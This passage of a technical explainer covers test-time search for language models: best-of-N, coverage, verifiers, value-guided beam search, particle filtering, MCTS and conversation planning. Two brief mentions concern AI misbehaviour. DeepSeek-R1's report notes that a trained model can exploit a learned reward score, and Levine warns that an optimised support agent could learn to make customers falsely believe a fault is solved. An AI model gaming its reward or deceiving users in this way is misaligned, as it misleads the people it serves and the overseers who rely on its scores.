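Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the same expression, averaged over many training questions. If training reached the maximum, a single draw from the trained model would be a draw from π*. In practice it falls short because training is finite and the same weights are used for every question. Developers can also train a model to imitate its own best-of-N answers.

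### Coverage and selection

On questions with a right answer, best-of-N can fail because the model never writes a correct answer or because the evaluator scores a wrong answer above a correct one. Coverage, also called pass@k, measures only the first kind of failure. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct, which is also the score best-of-N would achieve with a perfect evaluator.

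If each draw is correct with probability p, coverage of that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts will produce a correct answer within 100 draws 63% of the time, and within 460 draws 99% of the time. To measure coverage, researchers usually draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones and compute the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one of them:

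pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. With 2 correct answers among 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

When problems vary in difficulty, coverage after several draws is lower than the average success rate would suggest. Suppose a model succeeds half of the time on easy problems and 1% of the time on equally numerous hard ones. Its average success rate is 25.5%, which would suggest 95% coverage after ten draws. Actual coverage is 55%, because ten draws solve only about 10% of the hard problems. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that mixed difficulty always lowers coverage in this way. If success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over values between 0 and 1, the unsolved share shrinks as a power of the number of draws instead of exponentially.

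The gain from selection depends on how reliably the evaluator tells correct answers from wrong ones. If p is the chance that one draw is correct and q is the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one, a second draw changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2q − 1). With p = 0.4 and q = 0.7, accuracy rises from 40% to just under 50%. If q is below one half, the second draw lowers accuracy.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) extends this to large N. Best-of-N succeeds when the top-scoring correct answer outscores every wrong one. With a perfect evaluator, one correct answer is enough, so the failure rate falls exponentially, as (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single answer is correct. With an imperfect evaluator, each draw is also another chance for a wrong answer to score very well. If the scores of correct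 and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, the failure rate falls at best roughly as a power of N, and it can eventually rise.

### Early experiments

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used a trained evaluator to select among sampled solutions. They collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, known as GSM8K, and briefly trained one model on worked solutions. They then had it write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. For each test problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest.

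With enough training data, using the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times bigger, but with little data it didn't help. A large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues thought this suggested that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse signs of a wrong solution. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall.

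In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one draw, rose steadily on mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, but no model in the Pythia family solved any of them in 10,000 attempts. For many models and tasks, the logarithm of coverage followed a power law in the number of draws.

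The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" is on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in public software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39.

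The 56% figure is for a system that can use the benchmark's own tests to choose among its answers. A programmer fixing a new fault rarely has a test that already defines the correct repair. Even the benchmark's tests gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3% of the faults.

On mathematics problems without an automatic check, drawing more answers raised coverage but barely improved selection. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 draws to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority voting, a reward model and a combination of the two, and the largest improvement in accuracy over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. To check whether the extra coverage came from lucky guesses, they read 105 solutions with correct final answers on the easier GSM8K problems and found the reasoning sound in over 90%, which suggests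 that the selection methods were mostly missing sound solutions.

### Selection in current systems

Newer evaluators recover more of the available gain, but the amount varies a lot. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that a single attempt succeeded 55.0% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 software faults. Choosing among eight attempts with a newly trained verifier raised this to 68.2%, while two earlier verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6% on attempts by the same model. The new verifier reasons about an attempt before scoring it, which seems to help with the long records that software work produces.

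Selection added less in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which drew one attempt at each fault from each of three models. The models averaged 76.1%, the best of them scored 76.8%, and at least one of the three succeeded on 84.4% of the faults. Selecting among their attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the evaluator gave 78.2%, about a quarter of the way from the average to the 84.4% maximum. On hard geometry problems in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 draws raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but accuracy after selection stayed at about 38%.

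Spending more computation on judging answers doesn't necessarily lead a model to pick the correct one. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), models ranked 128 of their own answers. Extra computation made the rankings more stable, but some wrong answers consistently ranked above correct ones. Across six settings, accuracy levelled off 14.3 percentage points below coverage on average. The problem persisted with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than those in the early experiments. Averaging many judgements removes random errors, but not mistakes the model makes every time. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly proves that a model that can produce a good candidate can't necessarily recognise it, and that reliable selection needs further information, such as test results or a proof check.

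Training a model to judge can supply some of that information. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes 64 proofs of a problem, checks each one 64 times, then refines the best. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition where the best human scored 90. Mathematicians assessed the highest-scoring proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses a panel of model versions to evaluate olympiad proofs and stops searching once the panel accepts a proof unanimously or a fixed budget runs out. Both systems also revise their proofs between rounds, so their results don't isolate the effect of selection.

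Coverage can appear to reach a ceiling as more answers are drawn from one model, but this is a poor guide to what its successors can do. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* described 32 runs of GPT-5 on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Coverage grew more slowly than the logarithm of the number of runs and seemed to level off below 50%. Pooling every run of every available model gave coverage of 57%. Later models overtook those figures. Digital Applied (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and that Claude Fable 5 then solved about 88% of the hardest tier in the corrected set.

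### Why the draws need to differ

Two models with the same accuracy on a single attempt can gain very different amounts from sampling. Suppose one always solves the same 40% of problems and never solves the rest. Its coverage stays at 40% however many answers it writes. The other has a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, so five draws raise its coverage to 92%.

Further training often moves a model towards the first kind. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that as they trained their generator for longer, its accuracy on one attempt kept improving, but its coverage with 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes over the data and then fell. They therefore stopped after two passes. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in recent reasoning models, where gains in pass@1 often come with losses in pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning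 Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting coverage at several values of k up to 256, since reporting only one value can hide the loss.

Raising the temperature makes wording more varied, but the programs or proofs may still rest on the same idea. In *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) tested how much the idea matters. GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution ideas for each of 75 programming problems, and then 25 programs for each idea. Programs based on the same idea tended to nearly all pass or nearly all fail. It therefore makes more sense to vary the ideas than to write more programs for a bad one.

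Their method, PlanSearch, does this in words before the model writes any code:

1. Ask the model for observations about the problem, typically three to six.
2. Form every group of at most two observations, including the empty group. Six observations give 22 groups.
3. Show the model each group and ask for new observations that build on it, then form groups of these in the same way.
4. For each resulting set of observations, ask for a solution in plain language.
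5. Tell the model that this solution is wrong and ask for another, which doubles the number of ideas.
6. Turn each idea into pseudocode and then into a Python program.

The observations do not have to be correct, because they are used to make the model try different approaches. The model usually writes 300 to 400 programs for each problem.

On recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% with a single attempt. Repeated sampling raised coverage to 55.6% with 200 programs, and PlanSearch raised it to 77.0%. A simpler version that writes one idea and then one program, without the groups of observations, reached 70.2%, so most of the improvement over repeated sampling came from stating an idea first. PlanSearch uses more computation per program, but Wang and colleagues found that it still had higher coverage than repeated sampling at equal computation once the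 budget was large enough.

They also used a model to judge whether pairs of programs used similar ideas. The share of dissimilar pairs strongly predicted the relative gain from 1 to 200 attempts. Part of this link may come from how they measured the gain, because PlanSearch often lowers the single-attempt success rate, which makes any later improvement look larger. A user who wants only one answer may be better off without PlanSearch.

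All of these percentages measure coverage, so achieving them in practice still requires picking out the correct program from the attempts. The researchers used the problems' public example tests to discard programs that failed, and PlanSearch still had a clear lead at ten attempts. It had almost no advantage with o1-mini, an early model that already reasoned at length before answering. With that model, PlanSearch covered 91.3% of the problems and 200 ordinary attempts covered 90.8%.

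### Predicting the gain from a few draws

The average score in a small trial doesn't show how much better the best of 1,000 answers will be than the best of 100, because best-of-N depends on the highest scores. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways, and the scores for each beginning follow a bell curve, the first with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, the second with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The first beginning is better for a single draw. But the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 8.2 for the first beginning and 10.5 for the second.

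Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, estimate this from a small sample. They plotted 5,000 reward-model scores for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores had an irregular shape, but the top fifth closely matched the upper end of a bell curve. Their method therefore ignores the rest:

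1. Draw m answers, far fewer than N, and score them.
2. Keep the top tenth, and compute the mean and standard deviation of those scores.
3. Work out which full bell curve would have such a top tenth. Its standard deviation σ is about 2.43 times that of the top tenth, and its mean μ lies 1.755 × σ below the top tenth's mean.
4. Predict the best of N as μ + σ × E(N), where E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve.

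If the top tenth has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then σ is about 1.22 and μ about 5.87, and the predicted best score among 1,000 answers is 9.8. Li and colleagues prove that, if the tail has this shape, the error is roughly proportional to √(ln N / m). Forecasting for a much larger N therefore needs few extra trial draws.

A system with many questions can make a few trial draws on each, then use the forecasts to give more draws to the questions whose best score should rise most. Li and colleagues also use the forecasts within one question. Their program writes several 100-token beginnings, completes each several times, and uses its remaining answers to continue the beginning with the highest predicted maximum score. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a budget of 1,000 answers per problem, this method reached a total reward of 120.2 on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, compared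 with 92.9 for best-of-N.

Their rule for setting the trial size allows about 66 trial completions per beginning at a budget of 1,000, so each forecast is based on the six or seven highest scores. The totals in the comparison are also sums of a reward model's scores, not counts of correct answers. A beginning's highest scores can come from excellent completions or from wrong ones that the reward model overrates. The forecast treats these cases alike, but in the analysis by Yano and colleagues the result depends on which kind of completion scores highest.

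## Searching over unfinished and revised answers

Best-of-N finishes every answer before scoring any of them. If an evaluator can also score unfinished answers, a program can abandon weak ones early and use the computation for better ones.

Checking each step can greatly reduce the number of steps the model has to write. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each step right half of the time. A complete solution is right once in 1,024 attempts on average, so with best-of-N the model writes about 10,000 steps before it produces a correct one. With a perfect check after every step, the program can redraw each step until it is right, which takes two tries on average, or 20 steps for the whole solution. An imperfect check lets errors build up. If one in ten of the steps that pass is wrong, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the finished solutions contain no mistake.

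### What a value function has to predict

For a question x and an unfinished answer y₁, …, yₜ, the value function gives the expected final reward:

V(x, y₁, …, yₜ) = E[R | x, y₁, …, yₜ]

The average covers all the ways the answer might continue, so V depends on which model writes the rest. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V is the chance of success.

Suppose a model can begin an answer with step X or step Y. It begins with X 70% of the time and then succeeds 20% of the time. It begins with Y 30% of the time and then succeeds 60% of the time. A program can choose the first step in several ways and let the model finish the answer by ordinary sampling:

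| Rule for the first step | Takes X | Takes Y | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Plain sampling | 70% | 30% | 32% |
| Reweighting by success | 44% | 56% | 42.5% |
| Maximising value | 0% | 100% | 60% |

Reweighting multiplies each step's probability by its value, giving 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for X and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for Y. Dividing each product by their sum gives Y a probability of 0.18/0.32, or 56%. This is also the share of the model's successful answers that begin with Y.

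The program can go on reweighting at every later token:

q(next | text) = p(next | text) × V(text with next) / V(text)

Multiplying these factors along a whole answer cancels every intermediate V and leaves p(y | x) × R(x, y) / V(x). Failed answers get probability zero, and successful ones keep their relative probabilities. With an exact value function, every answer would succeed, as long as the model can succeed at all. But an exact value function for a mathematics problem would have to reflect each mistake as soon as it appeared, so researchers train approximations.

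Methods differ in what they train their scoring models to predict. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) defines the value of an unfinished solution as 1 if any continuation leads to a correct solution. This definition suits a search that is good at finding the best continuation. If the model will finish the answer in one attempt, the average correctness of its typical continuations is a better guide.

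A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the whole. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), some process reward models learn whether a step is correct and others learn how much it contributes to reaching the right answer. These can differ a lot, since a step like "Let n be an even number" is correct in almost any proof but usually doesn't make success more likely.

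### Guiding each token

The most direct way to use a value function is to adjust every token choice. The program adds each of the model's few most probable next tokens to the text in turn, scores each result, and picks the token with the best combination of log-probability and score. Considering ten tokens requires ten evaluations at every position.

This can make long texts much worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, tried two methods of this kind, ARGS and GenARM, on literary translation from Chinese to English. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 84.4 on a measure of translation quality without guidance, 64.0 with ARGS and 61.2 with GenARM. With guidance, about a third of the sentences had no counterpart in the other language, compared with a tenth without it. The researchers were proposing a rival method,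 but small differences in tuning are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

They attribute the problem to the distance between a single token and the final result. One more word rarely changes how good a long translation will be, so errors in the score can easily outweigh the real difference between two tokens. The ARGS reward model had also been trained on complete paragraphs, but here it had to score fragments.

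Longer pieces of an answer are easier to tell apart. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested pieces of 16 to 16,384 tokens on competition mathematics. Pieces of 4,096 tokens worked best at every budget tested, and shorter ones lowered accuracy.

### Beam search with an evaluator

Beam search can also rank unfinished answers by an evaluator's score instead of their probability:

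1. Start with k copies of the question.
2. Sample n different continuations of each unfinished answer, each one a reasoning step or a block of tokens.
3. Score all k × n results with a process reward model or value function.
4. Keep the best k and return to step 2 until the answers are complete.
5. Choose among the completed answers by score or by vote.

Each round produces k × n pieces, so the search generates about as much text as k × n independent answers, which makes it easy to compare with best-of-N at the same budget.

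To train their value model, Wang, Zhou and colleagues collected solutions to about 45,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, models of four sizes wrote 14 solutions. The researchers cut each solution at four random points and had a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, write a new ending from each cut. They labelled every token of the new ending with the final outcome (correct, incorrect or unfinished). The same label can be used for every token because the text after any token in the ending is a fair sample of how the small model continues from there. The method doesn't require researchers to define a reasoning step or people to judge individual steps.

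Their search sampled two continuations of each unfinished answer. They tested it on four sets of 30 competition problems, with a budget equivalent to 256 complete answers from the same small model:

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Majority vote weighted by value | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search, then weighted vote | 45.7% |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from drawing many answers and voting. Using the value model to weight the votes added 3.5 percentage points, and using it during the search added another 2.5. The second gain is not large relative to the reported uncertainty of 1 to 1.5 points on each figure, but a control experiment supports it. Choosing continuations at random, while keeping the weighted vote, gave lower accuracy than choosing them with the value model.

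The gain from search also depended on how the final answer was chosen. When the search returned the single highest-scoring answer instead of voting, it had no clear advantage over best-of-N. A beam can also fill up with similar beginnings that are all variations on one approach. At large budgets, several separate searches did better than one big search.

*KARL* (2026) applies this method to agents that look up information before answering. A value model with four billion weights compares two candidates for each step, which may be a search query, a summary or the final answer. The system can use more computation by repeating the whole search and combining the results.

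### Sequential Monte Carlo

Beam search discards every text outside the top k, so one bad score can eliminate the best approach. Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, keeps texts in proportion to their estimated value:

1. Start with many copies of the question.
2. Extend each copy by a piece sampled from the model.
3. Give each text the weight V(after the piece) / V(before it).
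4. Draw a new set of the same size, picking texts with probability proportional to weight. Good texts are often copied and poor ones often disappear.
5. Repeat to the end, using the actual reward in place of V for the finished answers.

With 1,000 copies of the X and Y problem, about 700 texts begin with X and 300 with Y. Weighting each X text by 0.2 and each Y text by 0.6 gives totals of 140 and 180, so the new set contains about 440 X texts and 560 Y texts, the same proportions that reweighting gave.

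Because the weights are ratios, later rounds can correct an early misjudgment. Suppose the value function swaps its estimates for X and Y, giving X 0.6 and Y 0.2. The new set then contains about 875 texts with X and 125 with Y, of which 175 with X and 75 with Y succeed. Each success gets a weight of 1 divided by the earlier estimate, so the weights total about 292 for X and 375 for Y. Y's share is again 56%. A beam search that kept only the higher-scoring first step would have lost Y.

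The correction works only if some copies of Y survive, and with only a handful, often none do. Talwar and colleagues found this problem in Power-SMC even with 64 texts. Running more copies reduces the risk but takes more computation.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from programs that play board games, builds up its estimates over repeated visits. Each node of the tree is an unfinished answer, and each branch is a possible next step. Every round has four phases:

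1. Selection. Starting from the question, follow the branch with the highest selection score until reaching a node with no branches yet.
2. Expansion. Sample several next steps from the model and add them to the tree.
3. Evaluation. Complete an answer from one of the new nodes and score it, or estimate the node's value directly. Completing an answer in this way is called a rollout.
4. Backup. Add the result to the average of every node on the path and increase each node's visit count by one.

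Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, use a selection score called PUCT, which earlier game-playing programs made popular:

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result so far of taking step a from unfinished answer s. P(s, a) is the probability the language model gives to that step, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken step a from s. The constant c sets how much the search explores. A step scores well if it has produced good results, or if the model gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it.

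The X and Y problem shows how the formula works. Let c be 1, count the starting node as visited once, and set Q to zero for an untried branch. One possible run of five rounds is:

| Round | Score of X | Score of Y | Branch taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | X | fails |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.42 | X | fails |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.52 | Y | succeeds |
| 4 | 0.47 | 1.30 | Y | fails |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | Y | succeeds |

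The search begins with X because the model gives it a higher probability. After two failures it tries Y, whose better results then keep it ahead. X's score still rises slowly as total visits grow, so if Y continues to succeed about 60% of the time, the search returns to X around the tenth round. In a real search, Y would also have branches, and the same rule would choose among them.

MCTS is slow because each choice depends on earlier results, which makes the rounds hard to run in parallel. Kim and colleagues start new rollouts before earlier ones have finished. They count the unfinished rollouts as visits, which lowers the score of branches already being explored and spreads the work over the tree.

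### Does tree search beat best-of-N?

The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports typical gains of 10% to 40% for tree search over greedy decoding in areas such as mathematics and programming. Greedy decoding produces only one answer, so a search that generates dozens of rollouts should also be compared with best-of-N or voting over a similar amount of text.

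Cinquin and colleagues made such a comparison on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to write the solutions and a process reward model from the same family to score them:

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 beams | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4% |
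| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

Neither beam search nor MCTS differed significantly from best-of-8, although both generated considerably more text. Best-of-8 would probably have compared even better on an exactly equal budget. Best-first search, which always extends the unfinished solution with the highest score and stops at the first complete one, did very badly.

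The step scores seem to have been the main weakness. Coverage with eight answers was 79.8%, so the model often wrote a correct solution that the evaluator failed to pick. The correlation between a solution's score and its correctness was about 0.5 near the end of the solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps from the end. Choosing from 20 candidates at each step instead of 6 didn't raise accuracy. Best-of-N avoids the less reliable early scores because it compares only finished answers, whereas a search has to use scores from the beginning.

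Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested the same process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, in their own search. Accuracy was 40.2% with the search, practically the same as the 39.8% from a weighted vote over complete answers. The two papers' results are therefore consistent for this evaluator, and the positive result came from a value model trained on the small model's own continuations. That value model's advantage shrank when it guided larger models. Search beat majority voting by 5.9 points for a model with seven billion weights and by 1.4 points for one with 14 billion, although the budgets also differed.

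### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek tried both process reward models and MCTS while developing R1, an influential reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists both as unsuccessful attempts. Most of the difficulties it describes concern training, although people often cite the paper as evidence against tree search.

The paper identifies three problems with process reward models. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. The model being trained can also exploit a learned score, and retraining the scorer takes further resources. In DeepSeek's experiments, the benefits didn't justify the extra computation during large-scale reinforcement learning. The paper still describes process reward models as good at ranking finished answers and useful for guiding a search.

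For MCTS, the team had the model divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, searched for solutions with a trained value model, and then trained both models on the solutions found. They hoped that repeating this cycle would keep improving both models, as it had in board games. But a text can continue in far more ways than a chess position can, and when the team limited the number of extensions at each node, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also guided every step of the search, and the team found it too hard to train well enough for the models to keep improving.

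The paper concludes that MCTS can improve answers at test time when used with a trained value model, but that repeated self-improvement through search remains difficult. It also notes that R1 sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of reasoning, so sampling several answers still helps. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote over 64 answers raised R1's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%.

### Adaptive search

A fixed search budget wastes computation on questions already solved and on ones the search is unlikely to solve. Kim and colleagues stop a search early in both cases. They score a solution by multiplying its step scores, none of which exceeds one, so a solution's score can't rise as it gets longer. If every unfinished solution in the tree is already below the acceptance threshold, continuing can't produce an acceptable one. This strict rule applied to only about 5% of problems in one test set, so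 they also ignore branches with a poor first step when deciding whether to stop.

Stopping early in both cases cut the 99th-percentile response time (the time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed) by a factor of about 1.5 compared with ordinary MCTS. Using the freed computation to run other searches in parallel cut it somewhat further. Accuracy on MATH500 changed by less than one percentage point. On 40 problems from another competition, the AMC, accuracy with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 72.5% to 65.0%, a difference of three problems.

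Ordinary MCTS was more accurate than beam search in all four of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, by 1.2 to 5 points. They also state that MCTS consistently beats best-of-N when it has a good evaluator, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't measure best-of-N themselves. Their results also show how to make MCTS faster, but don't refute Cinquin and colleagues' finding.

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, take a different approach and train the language model to forecast its own results. At each token, unused entries in the vocabulary carry a prediction of both the final score and the remaining length. The program then chooses which unfinished answers to continue, drop or branch by maximising

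expected best score − β × [α × total remaining tokens + (1 − α) × longest remaining answer]

where β is the price of computation and α sets the balance between total work and waiting time. The expected best score accounts for the other answers under way. If one unfinished answer has a 90% chance of success, a separate one with a 10% chance raises the chance that at least one succeeds by only one percentage point. Next to an answer with a 30% chance, it adds seven points.

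With Qwen3-1.7B, the method solved 65.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 53.1% for majority voting. On a mixture of easier and harder problems, it solved 92.2%, compared with 91.0%. The two methods were roughly matched on a measure that gives 90% of the weight to waiting time, which allowed the method to start up to eight answers in parallel while majority voting used three. The results therefore show a large benefit when someone is waiting for the answer to a hard problem, but they don't establish the same benefit per token. Manvi and colleagues also report an advantage when only total computation counts. They didn't compare the method with beam search.

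### Revising and recombining complete drafts

A search can also work with finished answers. Wei and colleagues describe trees in which each node is a complete solution and each branch is a revision of it. The evaluator can then run a whole program or read a whole translation instead of scoring fragments.

Combining parts of several drafts can be much more effective than choosing one. Suppose a text has ten sentences and the model translates each one well 70% of the time. All ten sentences are good in 3% of single drafts. Choosing the best of three drafts raises this to 8%, and choosing the best version of each sentence from the three drafts raises it to 76%. These figures assume that the sentences are independent and that the evaluator judges them perfectly.

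Textual model predictive control (TMPC), the method proposed by Wang, Chen and colleagues, does something similar. Model predictive control is a technique from engineering in which a controller plans several moves ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again from the new situation. TMPC adapts it to text:

1. Write several complete drafts.
2. Divide them into segments and score each one. A segment can be a sentence or a group of sentences. For programs, the equivalent is passing one more test.
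3. Store the best segments, replacing weaker ones as better ones appear.
4. Show the stored segments to the model and have it write new complete drafts that build on them.
5. Repeat, usually for three rounds.

TMPC raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's quality score on Chinese-to-English translation from 84.4 to 94.6, compared with 91.0 for best-of-60 and 93.5 for further training on good translations. For long chat replies, TMPC wrote ten drafts in total and did better than best-of-20 in comparisons judged by GPT-4. It solved 61% of 500 short programming tasks, while a rival method that revises answers using written criticism solved 48%.

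These gains are partly due to the choice of comparison. On translation into German, TMPC scored 91.7 and best-of-60 scored 82.7. The model without any search scored 89.0, so the evaluator was evidently poor at choosing among whole paragraphs. In the programming experiment, the same tests guided the revisions and decided the final result, so the 61% applies only when a user already has the tests. But reusing good segments does seem to help. When the researchers limited the method to revising one segment at a time and storing only one, translation quality didn't improve over the rounds.

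Evolutionary program search extends the idea to thousands of revisions. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, the user supplies a starting program and code to score new versions. The system keeps a collection of programs with their scores, shows some of them to a Gemini model, and asks it to change them. It then runs the changed program and adds it to the collection if it works. Because later prompts include earlier successes, one improvement can become the starting point for many others.

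AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. It also found a scheduling rule that, according to Google, recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. An automatic evaluator could check both results, the first exactly and the second by simulation. We can't tell from either figure how well the same Gemini models would have done by writing the same number of programs independently.

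*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes that comparison for a related system. GPT-5 proposed ideas for improving nanoGPT, a small program for training language models, and the system tested each idea by running it. In the evolutionary version, each round of 80 ideas could build on the results of earlier rounds. Best-of-N generated the same total number of ideas, up to 240, but independently. The two did about equally well in the first round, when there were no earlier results to use, and the evolutionary version was ahead in both later rounds.

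### When lookahead pays

The X and Y problem shows how reliable scores for unfinished answers have to be. Suppose the system can generate only three complete answers and has a perfect check for finished ones. Best-of-3 succeeds 69% of the time. A program that commits to Y and finishes it three times succeeds 94% of the time, but one that commits to X succeeds only 49% of the time. Searching therefore beats best-of-3 if the evaluator ranks Y above X at least 45% of the time.

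That requirement is low because the model usually begins with the worse step. If it began with Y 70% of the time, best-of-3 would succeed 86% of the time, and lookahead would need an evaluator that is right 83% of the time to do better. Lookahead is most useful when the model's most likely first steps are poor and the evaluator can identify them as poor.

For this kind of search to help, early mistakes must also greatly reduce the chance of success. If answers beginning with X succeeded 55% of the time, committing to X would lower the success rate over three attempts only from 94% to 91%. Reasoning models can often notice a mistake and return to an earlier point within a single answer, which makes a bad first step less harmful. This may be one reason simple sampling is hard to beat with such models, although DeepSeek's observation that R1 sometimes gets trapped suggests some early mistakes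 still matter.

The candidates must also differ, as in best-of-N. If they don't, asking for different approaches at the start, as PlanSearch does, may help more than extending the tree.

Finally, the program must be able to return to an earlier point and try something else. This is easy with a proof or a piece of code, but an agent can't unsend an email. It also can't restart a conversation with the same person, so searching over conversations requires a simulated user.

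## Asking a model how to reach a goal

A system that plans a conversation needs to predict how the other person will respond. Language models can do this because much of the text they learn from records people responding to each other.

### Levine's argument

Sergey Levine (2022), in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, begins by distinguishing a probable answer from a good one. The right answer to a mathematics problem is more probable than a wrong one only because people typed wrong answers less often.

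Levine argues that a language model, taken literally, predicts which buttons people press on a keyboard. That makes it a partial model of human behaviour, which a system can use to forecast how people will react. A separate optimiser then compares possible things to say by the reactions they are likely to bring, and chooses the one that best serves a stated goal.

The essay describes two ways to build such a system. A model-based system generates the other person's possible replies and uses them to plan, much as a chess program considers an opponent's moves. A model-free system instead trains a value function on top of the language model to estimate the final result directly, without generating those replies.

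Levine contrasts both with the training behind ChatGPT, which was then new. That training favoured answers that users liked, and the resulting system almost never asked clarifying questions. A clarifying question may disappoint as an answer but make the rest of the conversation go much better, like reply C at the support desk. An optimiser that scores conversations by how they end can credit the question for that improvement.

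Trial and error with real customers would take too many conversations, so Levine proposes offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records. Suppose one support worker calms angry customers but gives wrong technical answers, while another solves hard faults but only for patient customers. In the records, no angry customer with a hard fault leaves satisfied. A value function can still learn that calm customers are more likely to get a solution, and so recommend calming the customer first, then fixing the fault.

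The same method can also do harm. Levine notes that a support system might learn to make customers believe a fault is solved even if it isn't, and that sellers or propagandists could optimise for persuasion or deception.

### Two questions for a model

Suppose a model has learned from records of situations, actions and results. One can tell it that a case ended well and ask what the person did. Or one can propose an action, ask how the case will end, and repeat this for other actions. With s for the situation and a for the action, the two methods are:

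By conditioning on success: choose a according to p(a | s, success)

By predicting consequences: choose the a that maximises E[R | s, a]

The first looks like planning, but it is the same calculation as reweighting by success in the X and Y problem, so much imitation remains in it. An action scores well if it often works or if people often take it. At the support desk, this gives:

| Reply | Share of all replies | Chance of solving the problem | Share of solved cases |
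|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 43% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 36% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 21% |

Reply A precedes a solution most often, even though it is the worst of the three, because staff send it so often. Drawing replies in proportion to the last column solves 50% of problems, compared with 42% for plain sampling and 90% for always sending C.

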